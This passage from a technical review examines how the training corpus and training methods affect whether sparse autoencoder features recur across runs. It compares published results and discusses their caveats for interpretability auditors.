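The ranking may not hold more widely. One of the corpora was TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories, and dictionaries trained on it overlapped less with those trained on the web corpora than the latter did with each other. The seed's effect also grew sharply with dictionary width, and the widest dictionary had only 12,288 features. In the much wider Llama SAEs of Paulo and Belrose, SAEs trained from two different seeds shared just 30% of their features, so changing the corpus could have lowered the share by at most 30 points. The post covers one model and two seeds, and its author warns that nearest-neighbour matching may overstate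 the overlap.

SAEs trained on different corpora with the same L1 penalty weight can end up with different numbers of active features. Some of the apparent effect of the corpus may then come from this difference in sparsity.

### Text written by the model itself

SAEs trained from different seeds might learn different features partly because the training text is unfamiliar to the network. Cho, Oh and colleagues tested this in *FaithfulSAE* (2025) by training SAEs on text generated by the network itself. They prompted each model with only the start-of-text token and trained TopK SAEs on about 100 million tokens of its output. For comparison, they trained SAEs for two Pythia models on instruction-and-answer datasets, which they expected to be unfamiliar to these models. The table gives the proportion of features that SAEs from two seeds have in common, based on one-to-one matching of their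 decoder directions.

| Training text | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | 71.5% | 29.1% |
| Alpaca instructions | 71.4% | 22.3% |
| Open-Instruct | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| FLAN | 61.1% | 12.8% |

The model's own text gave higher agreement than Alpaca, by 10 features out of 14,336 for the smaller model and about 7 percentage points for the larger. FLAN gave much lower agreement for both models. Text from the other Pythia model also gave lower agreement than the model's own text, at 68.9% for the smaller model and 22.9% for the larger.

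Against ordinary web text, the method did not help.

| Model | Own text | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

The model's own text gave lower agreement in nine of these ten comparisons. Cho and colleagues suggest that this is because web text is already familiar to the models and the generated text was not varied enough. Both explanations are plausible, but each percentage comes from a single pair of seeds, so differences of one or two points may be noise.

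All these percentages correspond to $s_{11}$ or $s_{22}$ in the design above. They measure how reliably repeated training on one corpus produces the same dictionary, but determining whether two corpora produce the same one also requires $s_{12}$.

One drawback of the method is that the network must generate the whole corpus one token at a time before SAE training can start. The generated text also has gaps. For Gemma, it included 93% of the tokens in the vocabulary, but only 0.4% ever began a text. A model that writes freely may also seldom produce the situations in which a rare behaviour occurs, which would make the method less useful to an auditor looking for that behaviour.

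In return, reconstructions from these SAEs gave the most accurate classifiers in 12 of 18 comparisons with SAEs trained on web text, though two of the 12 margins were below 0.05 percentage points. In five of seven models, these SAEs also had fewer features that were active on more than a tenth of random token sequences. This gain is small because such features made up less than 0.6% of the dictionary whichever corpus was used.

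### One direction, two corpora

A corpus can also determine how well a dictionary represents a particular concept. In an early case study from 2024, researchers trained two SAEs on activations from Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. One was trained on the Pile, which is mostly web text and other documents, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chat models. Both were ReLU SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on 400 million tokens in the model's chat format. The next table shows how well each reconstructed the model's activations on both kinds of text.

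| Trained on | Tested on | Active features | Explained variance | Rise in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 0.390 |
| The Pile | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 0.502 |
| The Pile | The Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 0.280 |
| Chat | The Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 0.616 |

On each kind of text, the SAE trained on the other kind explained about 6 percentage points less variance and used more features. These averages come from only 20 excerpts per corpus.

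The researchers then tried to reconstruct the refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's average activations at the end of harmful and harmless instructions. For each SAE, they selected the features whose average strength differed most between the two groups and fitted a weighted sum of them to the direction. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 features to achieve a lower error than a single feature from the chat SAE. The direction recovered from the chat SAE's full reconstructions was also closer to the original than the one recovered from the Pile SAE's.

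The case study trained only one SAE per corpus, so it cannot compare seeds, as the researchers acknowledge. Two additional SAEs partly make up for this. One was trained on only the instructions from the chat data, about 100 million tokens, and the other on the full conversations but with activations from the base model. Both reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile SAE for the chat model. If the four SAEs were ranked at random, the Pile SAE would come last a quarter of the time. The corpus seems the more likely explanation, especially given the difference between one feature and more than 32, but the evidence is not conclusive.

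The SAE from the base model also suggests that the corpus matters more than whether the activations come from the base or the chat model. Consistent with this, Galichin and colleagues later found that switching the text to conversations hurt reconstruction more than switching to the chat model did.

Their work also limits the finding. They built a direction from features of a web-text SAE, which had twice as many features as the Qwen SAEs. This direction only partly matched the refusal direction, but removing it suppressed refusals as effectively as removing the refusal direction itself. A web-text dictionary can thus capture the part of a direction that matters for behaviour even if it reconstructs the whole direction poorly.

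### Dictionaries for a single subject

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs for two Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance than the general Gemma Scope SAEs at the same sparsity. A linear function of the activation also predicted less of the medical SAEs' reconstruction error, which suggests that they had learned features that the general ones missed.

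The size of this advantage may have little to do with medicine. About 94% of the examples came from a single collection of entrance-exam questions, and all the examples followed the same layout. The medical SAEs could learn that layout, whereas the Gemma Scope SAEs weren't trained specifically on text in that layout. The descriptions of the data and the evaluation also don't mention a held-out split. If the training text included the test text, this would have helped the medical SAEs further, though probably only slightly except for the widest. The widest had about a million features and was trained on 49 million tokens, or only about 47 tokens per feature.

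Muhamed, Diab and Smith (*Decoding Dark Matter*, 2024; later in Findings of NAACL 2025) instead fine-tuned a general SAE on a particular subject. For physics, they used a 9,200-token sample from research papers to find 13.9 million tokens of related text in a web corpus, then trained a Gemma-2B SAE on that text for another 1,000 steps. They tested the result on physics papers and on physics instructions, a format absent from the sample.

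Averaged over three seeds, the specialised SAEs damaged the model's predictions on physics less than an SAE that had continued training on the whole web corpus did. Finding the training text by similarity of meaning worked better than finding it by keywords, which did especially badly on the instructions. Training repeatedly on the original sample improved results on papers but worsened them on instructions, which suggests that the SAE was fitting the format rather than the subject.

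To check for rare concepts, Muhamed and colleagues counted how many tokens were among the ten that at least one feature promotes most strongly in the model's output. The specialised SAE covered more of the rare tokens in physics papers. They improved this further by changing the loss. With per-activation losses $L_1,\dots,L_N$, they minimise

$$\frac1t\ln\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{tL_i}\Big),$$

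which approaches the average loss as *t* goes to 0 and the largest loss as *t* grows. Suppose 99 activations have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 1. The one activation has 1% of the weight in an ordinary average, but with *t* = 10 it has about 99%. Training then has a strong incentive to represent the rare case, at the price of a slightly higher average error. Features also became broader, so an auditor might miss fewer cases of a rare concept but be less able to tell similar concepts apart.

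One practical test used a classifier that had learned to rely on gender when telling professors from nurses. Removing gender-related features raised accuracy for the worst-served group to 76.0% with the general SAEs and 88.5% with the specialised ones. Also retraining the classifier raised these figures to 89.0% and 89.5%, nearly eliminating the advantage of the specialised SAEs.

None of these results shows that specialised features recur. Two specialised SAEs fine-tuned from the same general SAE may share features even if those features would not recur in SAEs trained from random weights. A test of recurrence needs a separately trained general SAE as the starting point for each seed.

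### Choosing a broad or a narrow corpus

The main argument for training on a narrow corpus is that a dictionary can hold only a limited number of features. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 34-million-feature SAE that had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model, Claude 3 Sonnet, could list them all. Suppose that a concept's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, and that a dictionary has room for the 32,768 most frequent concepts. The millionth most frequent concept in web text then gets no feature. If it is 100 times as frequent in a narrow corpus, and the concepts ranked above it are no more frequent than before, it rises to about 10,000th place and gets a feature.

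The effect on common features is less clear. O'Neill and colleagues argue that a narrow corpus reduces splitting, but their evaluation does not test this. If the dictionary's width stays the same, a narrow corpus seems at least as likely to increase splitting, because a subject with fewer concepts leaves more features free to divide the common ones. A narrower corpus may therefore just need a smaller dictionary. Muhamed and colleagues found that specialisation with the ordinary loss did not make features easier to describe, which would fit finer splitting.

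Narrowing the corpus can also remove the contrasts that separate two features. In the Qwen study, the most important feature of the chat SAE was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. If nearly every harmful request in the corpus leads to a refusal, researchers can't tell from the data whether the feature represents the harm or the refusal. Adding harmful requests that the model answers, and harmless ones that it refuses, would help separate harm from refusal.

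A narrow dictionary is less accurate on text outside its subject, as the chat SAE was on the Pile. The drop in accuracy can be much larger, as it was when Koriagin and colleagues fine-tuned a whole SAE on UN debates. An auditor who already knows which behaviour to look for can accept this drop and train on transcripts where the behaviour is frequent, along with similar transcripts without it. A broad corpus is safer for surveying what a network represents, because a narrow one leaves out whatever the researcher did not think to include.

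## Training dictionaries whose features recur

Training runs produce different features when several dictionaries score about equally well on the training objective. Most methods for making features recur therefore restrict which dictionaries training can return. Some restrict the features, some fix their order or how often they are active, and others combine several runs into one dictionary. FaithfulSAE instead changes the training text and leaves the objective unchanged. Each of these methods increases some measure of agreement between runs, but agreement can increase without the dictionary improving.

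### Agreement without learning

If a procedure ignored the activations and always returned the same 16,384 random directions, every feature would recur in every run with a cosine similarity of 1, but the features would contain no information about the network. Similarly, when a method pulls all runs towards a common starting point, part of their agreement comes from that starting point rather than from the activations.

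In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M with two text corpora, the Pile and Dolma. When both runs started from the same weights, the average cosine similarity between matched features reached 0.8 for their own method, which orders the features. They suspect that the later features in the order had hardly moved during training, and a comparison with the initial weights supports this.

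SAEs from different runs can also learn similar features because they were trained to match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* describes Mutual Feature Regularization, which trains several SAEs in parallel and encourages them to learn similar features. Similarity within such a group is no evidence that the features come from the network. To test that, a researcher would have to train two separate groups and compare features between them.

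Dictionaries can agree with each other without having learned much about the network, so agreement needs further checks. Held-out reconstruction error needs a random baseline, because even random features reconstruct part of an activation. By a rough calculation, an encoder that picks the 64 best of 16,384 random features in 768 dimensions can account for about 45% of the squared length of an activation with no preferred direction. The network's loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activations shows whether the reconstruction keeps the information the network uses. The baselines for agreement should include random dictionaries, the same dictionaries before training, and SAEs trained on an untrained copy of the network.

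The remaining check uses synthetic data because researchers can tell whether the runs agree on the right features only when the true features are known. Wang and colleagues built 80-dimensional activations, each the sum of five of 100 true features, and trained ten SAEs of each type. Their comparison includes Matryoshka SAEs, which require each of a few nested groups of features to reconstruct the activation on its own. The agreement columns give the average cosine similarity after features are matched one to one.

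| SAE type | Agreement between runs | Agreement with true features | Reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.572 | 0.479 | 0.0257 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.538 | 0.502 | 0.0339 |
| Matryoshka, random groups | 0.531 | 0.480 | 0.0309 |
| Ordered | 0.664 | 0.814 | 0.0073 |

Of the first three types, TopK has the highest agreement between runs and, by a tiny margin, the lowest agreement with the true features. TopK runs agree more with each other than with the true features, so they evidently share directions that are not true features.

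### Building features from data points

An ordinary SAE can place a feature anywhere in the activation space. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, instead make each feature a weighted average of data points, plus a small correction:

$$d_j=\sum_i w_{ji}\,c_i+r_j,\qquad w_{ji}\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_{ji}=1,\quad \|r_j\|_2\le\delta .$$

The points $c_i$ are 32,000 cluster centres that k-means finds beforehand, because using every activation would require far too many weights. Training adjusts the weights and the corrections but not the centres. The corrections are needed because averages of cluster centres can't reach the most extreme activations.

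Fel and colleagues tested the method on a TopK SAE for image models. With a dictionary of 2,000 features for DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between matched features in different runs rose from 0.542 to 0.927. Explained variance hardly changed, going from 89.5% to 89.3%.

Some of that agreement may come from the method's starting point. In the published pseudocode, feature *j* starts exactly at centre *j*. If the four runs used the same centres, they all started from the same dictionary, whatever the seed. Fitting new centres for each run, on a separate sample of images, would remove this doubt.

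The features are also more alike within each dictionary. The stable rank, which is the total squared length of the features divided by the squared length along their strongest common direction, fell from 141.6 to 5.9. This means about 17% of the squared length lies along a single direction, compared with 0.7% for TopK. Features that point partly in the same direction have higher cosines with one another, so the null for this dictionary is also higher. The largest cosine between two features of the same dictionary was 0.973, compared with 0.728 for TopK, and features this similar also make the code less stable.

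A test with known objects gives better evidence that the features are meaningful. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects drawn from a set of 9 to 20, and trained SAEs with exactly one feature per object. They measured how accurately the best single feature indicated whether an object was present. On DINOv2, accuracy was 0.81 for TopK and 0.94 for the archetypal SAE with corrections. Always answering "absent" would score between 0.56 and 0.80, depending on the number of objects in the set. The archetypal SAE therefore clearly learned something, but TopK may have learned little.

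Results on a real classifier depended on the number of features. Fel and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each class direction in the final layer of ConvNeXt, an image classifier, and the closest feature. With 32,000 features and δ = 1, the average was 0.56, compared with 0.17 for TopK. With 512 features and the same δ, it was 0.12, worse than TopK.

The method may not carry over to language models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text activations and could not get competitive reconstruction.

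### Penalising the weights

A simpler restriction adds the squared size of the weights to the loss:

$$\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda_w\big(\|W_{\text{enc}}\|_F^2+\|W_{\text{dec}}\|_F^2\big).$$

If the decoder's columns must have length 1, they add a constant to the penalty, so the penalty acts only on the encoder. A feature then shrinks to zero if it improves the reconstruction too little to offset its penalty.

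Jedryszek and Crook tested this on Pythia-70M, using TopK SAEs with 16,384 features and three seeds. The penalty raised the shared proportion of live features from under 2% to about 35% under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, which compares encoders as well as decoders.

Most of this increase comes from a smaller denominator. At *k* = 40, the penalty left only 1,699 live features. The number of shared features therefore rose from fewer than 330 to about 600, while more than 14,000 other features disappeared. The starting percentage was also low compared with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on Pythia-160M.

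Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller dictionary trained without the penalty would learn largely similar features, but they did not train one. Until someone does, it is reasonable to treat the penalty as an automatic way of choosing the dictionary's size.

They also tested steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model generates text. A language model judged whether the text changed in line with the feature's description. The success rate was 6.3% for the unpenalised SAE and 13.0% for the penalised one. The 13.0% excludes 115 of the penalised SAE's 300 sampled features, which had no valid description, and counting those as failures lowers it to 8.0%. All 300 features sampled from the unpenalised SAE had valid descriptions.

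In their experiment on images of handwritten digits, the result depended heavily on the matching rule. The penalty raised the proportion of live features that were strictly shared from 1.7% to 22.5%, but the proportion that matched by decoder direction alone fell from 48% to 43%.

### Putting the features in order

The usual loss stays the same if two features swap places. Wang and colleagues remove this freedom by requiring the first ℓ features to reconstruct the activation without the rest, for every ℓ:

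$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{p}\pi_\ell\,\Big\|x-\sum_{j\le\ell}z_j d_j\Big\|_2^2 ,$$

where the weights $\pi_\ell$ sum to 1. The first feature contributes to every term, so it has to be useful by itself, while the last contributes to only one.

Ordering the features can also fix the choice of axes within a subspace. A linear autoencoder with fewer features than dimensions normally determines only the subspace that its features span. Rippel and colleagues showed in 2014 that, for perpendicular features, a loss of this kind singles out the principal components in order of variance. It can't fix the axes where the activations vary equally in all directions of the subspace, because the axes then can't be ranked by variance.

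Wang and colleagues state a recovery theorem for sparse dictionaries. Under this theorem, given exact data, non-negative strengths and the spark condition, the best solution is the true dictionary with the most frequent features first. The proof assumes this order without justifying it, but the loss depends on error, and a rare feature with large strengths can reduce the error more than a common one.

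The solution with the lowest loss may not contain the true features. In the earlier example of two equally common true features 60 degrees apart, a single feature midway between them has a squared error of 0.25. The true dictionary has no error when both of its features are available, but the first feature alone misses half of the activations completely, so its average error is 0.5. The midway feature therefore gives a lower loss when $\pi_1$ is above one half, so the theorem seems to need a further condition.

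The large gain on synthetic data in the table above also involved a training schedule that freezes the features one after another, which Wang and colleagues didn't use on language models. In a second synthetic test, with 32 features in 16 dimensions, the ordered SAE matched the true features about as well as TopK did but had a higher reconstruction loss.

The experiment on Gemma-2-2B used SAEs with 4,096 features and compared nine seeds. The early features of the ordered SAEs agreed better across seeds than those of Matryoshka SAEs with random groups, but this advantage disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 features. Over the whole dictionary, the ordered SAEs agreed less. On Pythia-70M, the advantage ended at about 128 features. The ordered SAEs had slightly worse reconstruction on Gemma, so the comparison used checkpoints with similar loss. They also took more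 compute to train.

Ordering the features may suit someone who needs a short list of the major ones, but it is less suitable for an auditor looking for a rare feature, which probably comes late in the order.

### Setting how often features are active

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, control how often each feature is active. They divide the dictionary into groups, ten by default, with target frequencies from 10% to 0.01% of inputs. Gradient training adjusts all parameters except the encoder offsets. At regular intervals, the algorithm lowers the offset of any feature that is active more often than its target and raises that of any feature that is almost never active.

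The targets act as upper limits, because training does not correct a feature that stays well below its target. For 66,000 features with targets spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, the limits add up to about 1,200 active features per input. The actual number can be lower, so researchers have to measure it before comparing the SAE's reconstruction with another's.

The idea behind the method is that an SAE feature learns a true feature reliably when the two have similar frequencies. Let *f* be the share of inputs that contain the true feature, and *q* the share on which the SAE feature is active. Apart from logarithmic factors, Chen and colleagues find that learning succeeds when

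$$f\;\lesssim\;q\;\lesssim\;\min\{\sqrt f,\;nf\}.$$

For Gemma-2-2B, with *n* = 2,304, a true feature present in one in 10,000 inputs requires a *q* between 0.01% and 1%. Several of the ten targets fall in that range, so nobody needs to know *f* in advance.

Chen and colleagues expect the range to be narrow for real networks, because they have far more features than dimensions. But in their formula, the tighter limit *nf* applies only when *f* is below 1/*n*², about one in 5 million for Gemma, so the range may be wide for all but extremely rare features.

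They prove that a training algorithm with adaptive offsets recovers every true feature of data from their statistical model. This goes further than the uniqueness theorems, which describe the best solution but not whether training reaches it. The model assumes that every activation is an exact mixture of a few true features with non-negative strengths. The proof also requires the offsets to keep the activation frequencies in the right range. The version with several groups is a practical extension of the algorithm in the proof.

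Real activations are unlikely to meet these assumptions. In the controlled experiments, the true features are drawn as independent random directions with equal frequencies. In a language model, some features occur only together with others. For example, "is the word *short*" occurs only with "begins with S". Setting the right frequency for "begins with S" would make that feature less likely to stay inactive on many S words, but it wouldn't determine which words it is active on.

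Chen and colleagues report that, on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, the method trades off reconstruction and sparsity about as well as TopK, with significantly higher agreement between seeds and 99% of features alive. These results would make it the most attractive single-run method here for language models. TopK is a weak baseline for agreement, though, since SAEs with an L1 penalty were also far more stable than TopK on GPT-2.

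### Combining several runs

A researcher can also use the differences between several training runs instead of constraining one. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) combines eight SAEs in two ways. Naive bagging trains them from different initial weights and averages their reconstructions. Boosting trains them in sequence, each on the error left by the ones before, and sums their reconstructions. Either ensemble is equivalent to one large dictionary containing all its members' features.

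The next table compares these ensembles with a single wide SAE that has the same number of features and similar sparsity. GELU-1L is a one-layer language model.

| Model | Explained variance: wide SAE | Bagging | Boosting | Agreement: wide SAE | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 0.946 | 0.895 | 0.961 | 0.372 | 0.745 | 0.707 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.987 | 0.929 | 0.998 | 0.204 | 0.731 | 0.680 |
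| Gemma-2-2B | 0.948 | 0.974 | 0.995 | 0.268 | 0.633 | 0.583 |

The wide SAEs are a weak baseline for agreement between runs. The score is based on each feature's highest cosine similarity with any feature in four other runs. For Pythia-160M, with 768 dimensions and a few hundred thousand candidate features, chance would give about 0.18, so the wide SAE's score of 0.204 means that it has almost no reproducible features.

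Comparing an ensemble with one of its members has a different problem, which is that a feature has more chances to find a match when the other runs are ensembles too. If a feature has a 10% chance of a match in any one independent SAE, it has a 34% chance of a match in at least one of four SAEs, but a 97% chance in four ensembles of eight, which contain 32 SAEs in total. Bagging therefore raises the score even though every member is an ordinary SAE and none of its features has become more reproducible. The ensemble does cover more of what different runs can find, which helps someone looking for a particular feature, but they have to search through eight times as many features.

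Bagging also leaves many near-copies of features in the dictionary. In Gadgil and colleagues' version of the test with professors and nurses, removing 20 gender-related features achieved 2.1% of the possible improvement with bagging, 4.7% with the wide SAE and 6.6% with boosting. Bagging probably did worst because other copies of the removed features still carried the information about gender.

Both ensembles require eight training runs, and each input activates features from all eight members. Boosting can't train its members in parallel.

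Gerasimov and colleagues avoid the copies by building a new dictionary of the original size. They pool the features of several TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2 and go through them one by one, dropping any feature whose cosine similarity to one already kept is 0.7 or more. They then estimate how often each remaining feature recurs across the source runs and use the 16,384 most frequent as the initial dictionary of a new SAE. They tune this SAE on about 2 million tokens.

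Tuning matters because the selected features come from different dictionaries and were not trained together. Gerasimov and colleagues plot explained variance during tuning but do not state its starting value. By the end, it had recovered to nearly that of the original SAE, which is about 0.89 for an ordinary TopK SAE in this setting. A dictionary of the least frequent features ended with lower explained variance than even an SAE trained from random weights on the same 2 million tokens.

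The pooled dictionary did slightly better than a standard SAE on two tests from SAEBench and slightly worse on two others:

| Test | Standard SAE | Pooled dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Classification with the best single feature | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing an unwanted correlation | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Changing one concept without affecting others | 0.107 | 0.090 |

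A small number of source runs was enough to exclude most unstable features. But with only four runs, each recurrence estimate uses just three comparisons, and a feature that recurs half the time has a one in eight chance of matching in all three. Tuning also moved some features towards less reproducible directions, so recurrence measured before tuning overstates how often the finished dictionary's features recur. The most convincing test would be to build two pooled dictionaries from separate sets of runs, tune both and match their features.

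### What agreement costs

Restricting the choice of dictionaries can't lower the minimum error on the training sample. If a restricted SAE reconstructs better than an unrestricted one, as the ordered SAE did on synthetic data, the unrestricted SAE's training must not have reached the best solution available to it. Otherwise, a researcher should expect to lose some accuracy in exchange for agreement and has to decide how much to accept.

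Another experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues shows the exchange directly. Unstable features contribute little to reconstruction, which suggests that they lie in directions where the activations vary little. With $e=\hat x-x$ and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, Gerasimov and colleagues replaced the squared error by

$$e^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-\alpha}e .$$

For α = 0, this is the usual squared error. As α rises to 1, errors in directions with little variance count for more. If λ is negligible and one direction has a hundredth of the variance of another, errors in it get 10 times the weight at α = 0.5 and 100 times at α = 1. Increasing α reduced the share of unstable features but substantially lowered explained variance.

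Pooling avoided this loss because it uses information from other training runs, but it requires doing those runs. Gerasimov and colleagues point out that their result doesn't show that a single run could avoid the loss.

Selecting features by how often they recur also tends to remove rare ones, and explained variance hardly changes when they are lost. Before adopting a more stable dictionary, an auditor should compare its reconstruction error and patched loss with those of the less stable one on text that contains the rare behaviour.

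### Choosing a method

Someone who only needs low error has no reason to spend extra compute on making features recur. A single TopK or JumpReLU SAE is enough, with the number of active features set by what the application can handle. Boosting reduces the error further if there is enough compute for eight times the training and the larger code is acceptable. Candidates should be compared on held-out error and patched loss, at equal numbers of active features.

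Researchers who want to publish named features that others can find again should train several SAEs with independent seeds, name only the features that recur, and report how often each one does. This needs no new method, and the unnamed features can stay in the dictionary. If only a few runs are possible, a narrower dictionary or an L1 penalty is a reasonable choice on models where it has proved more stable, though it loses some accuracy. For image models, an archetypal SAE is worth trying, provided that each run gets its own cluster centres. Publishing the weights lets others use the same features, but independent runs are still needed to show that a feature isn't an accident of one run.

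An auditor who needs both low error and recurring features can start with a pooled dictionary from about ten runs. After tuning it, the auditor should measure how often its features reappear in runs that supplied none of them, and keep the rest of the pool to search for rare behaviours. Where ten runs are impractical, training with target activation frequencies is a promising alternative, since it needs only one run to produce the dictionary and a few more to check that its features recur.
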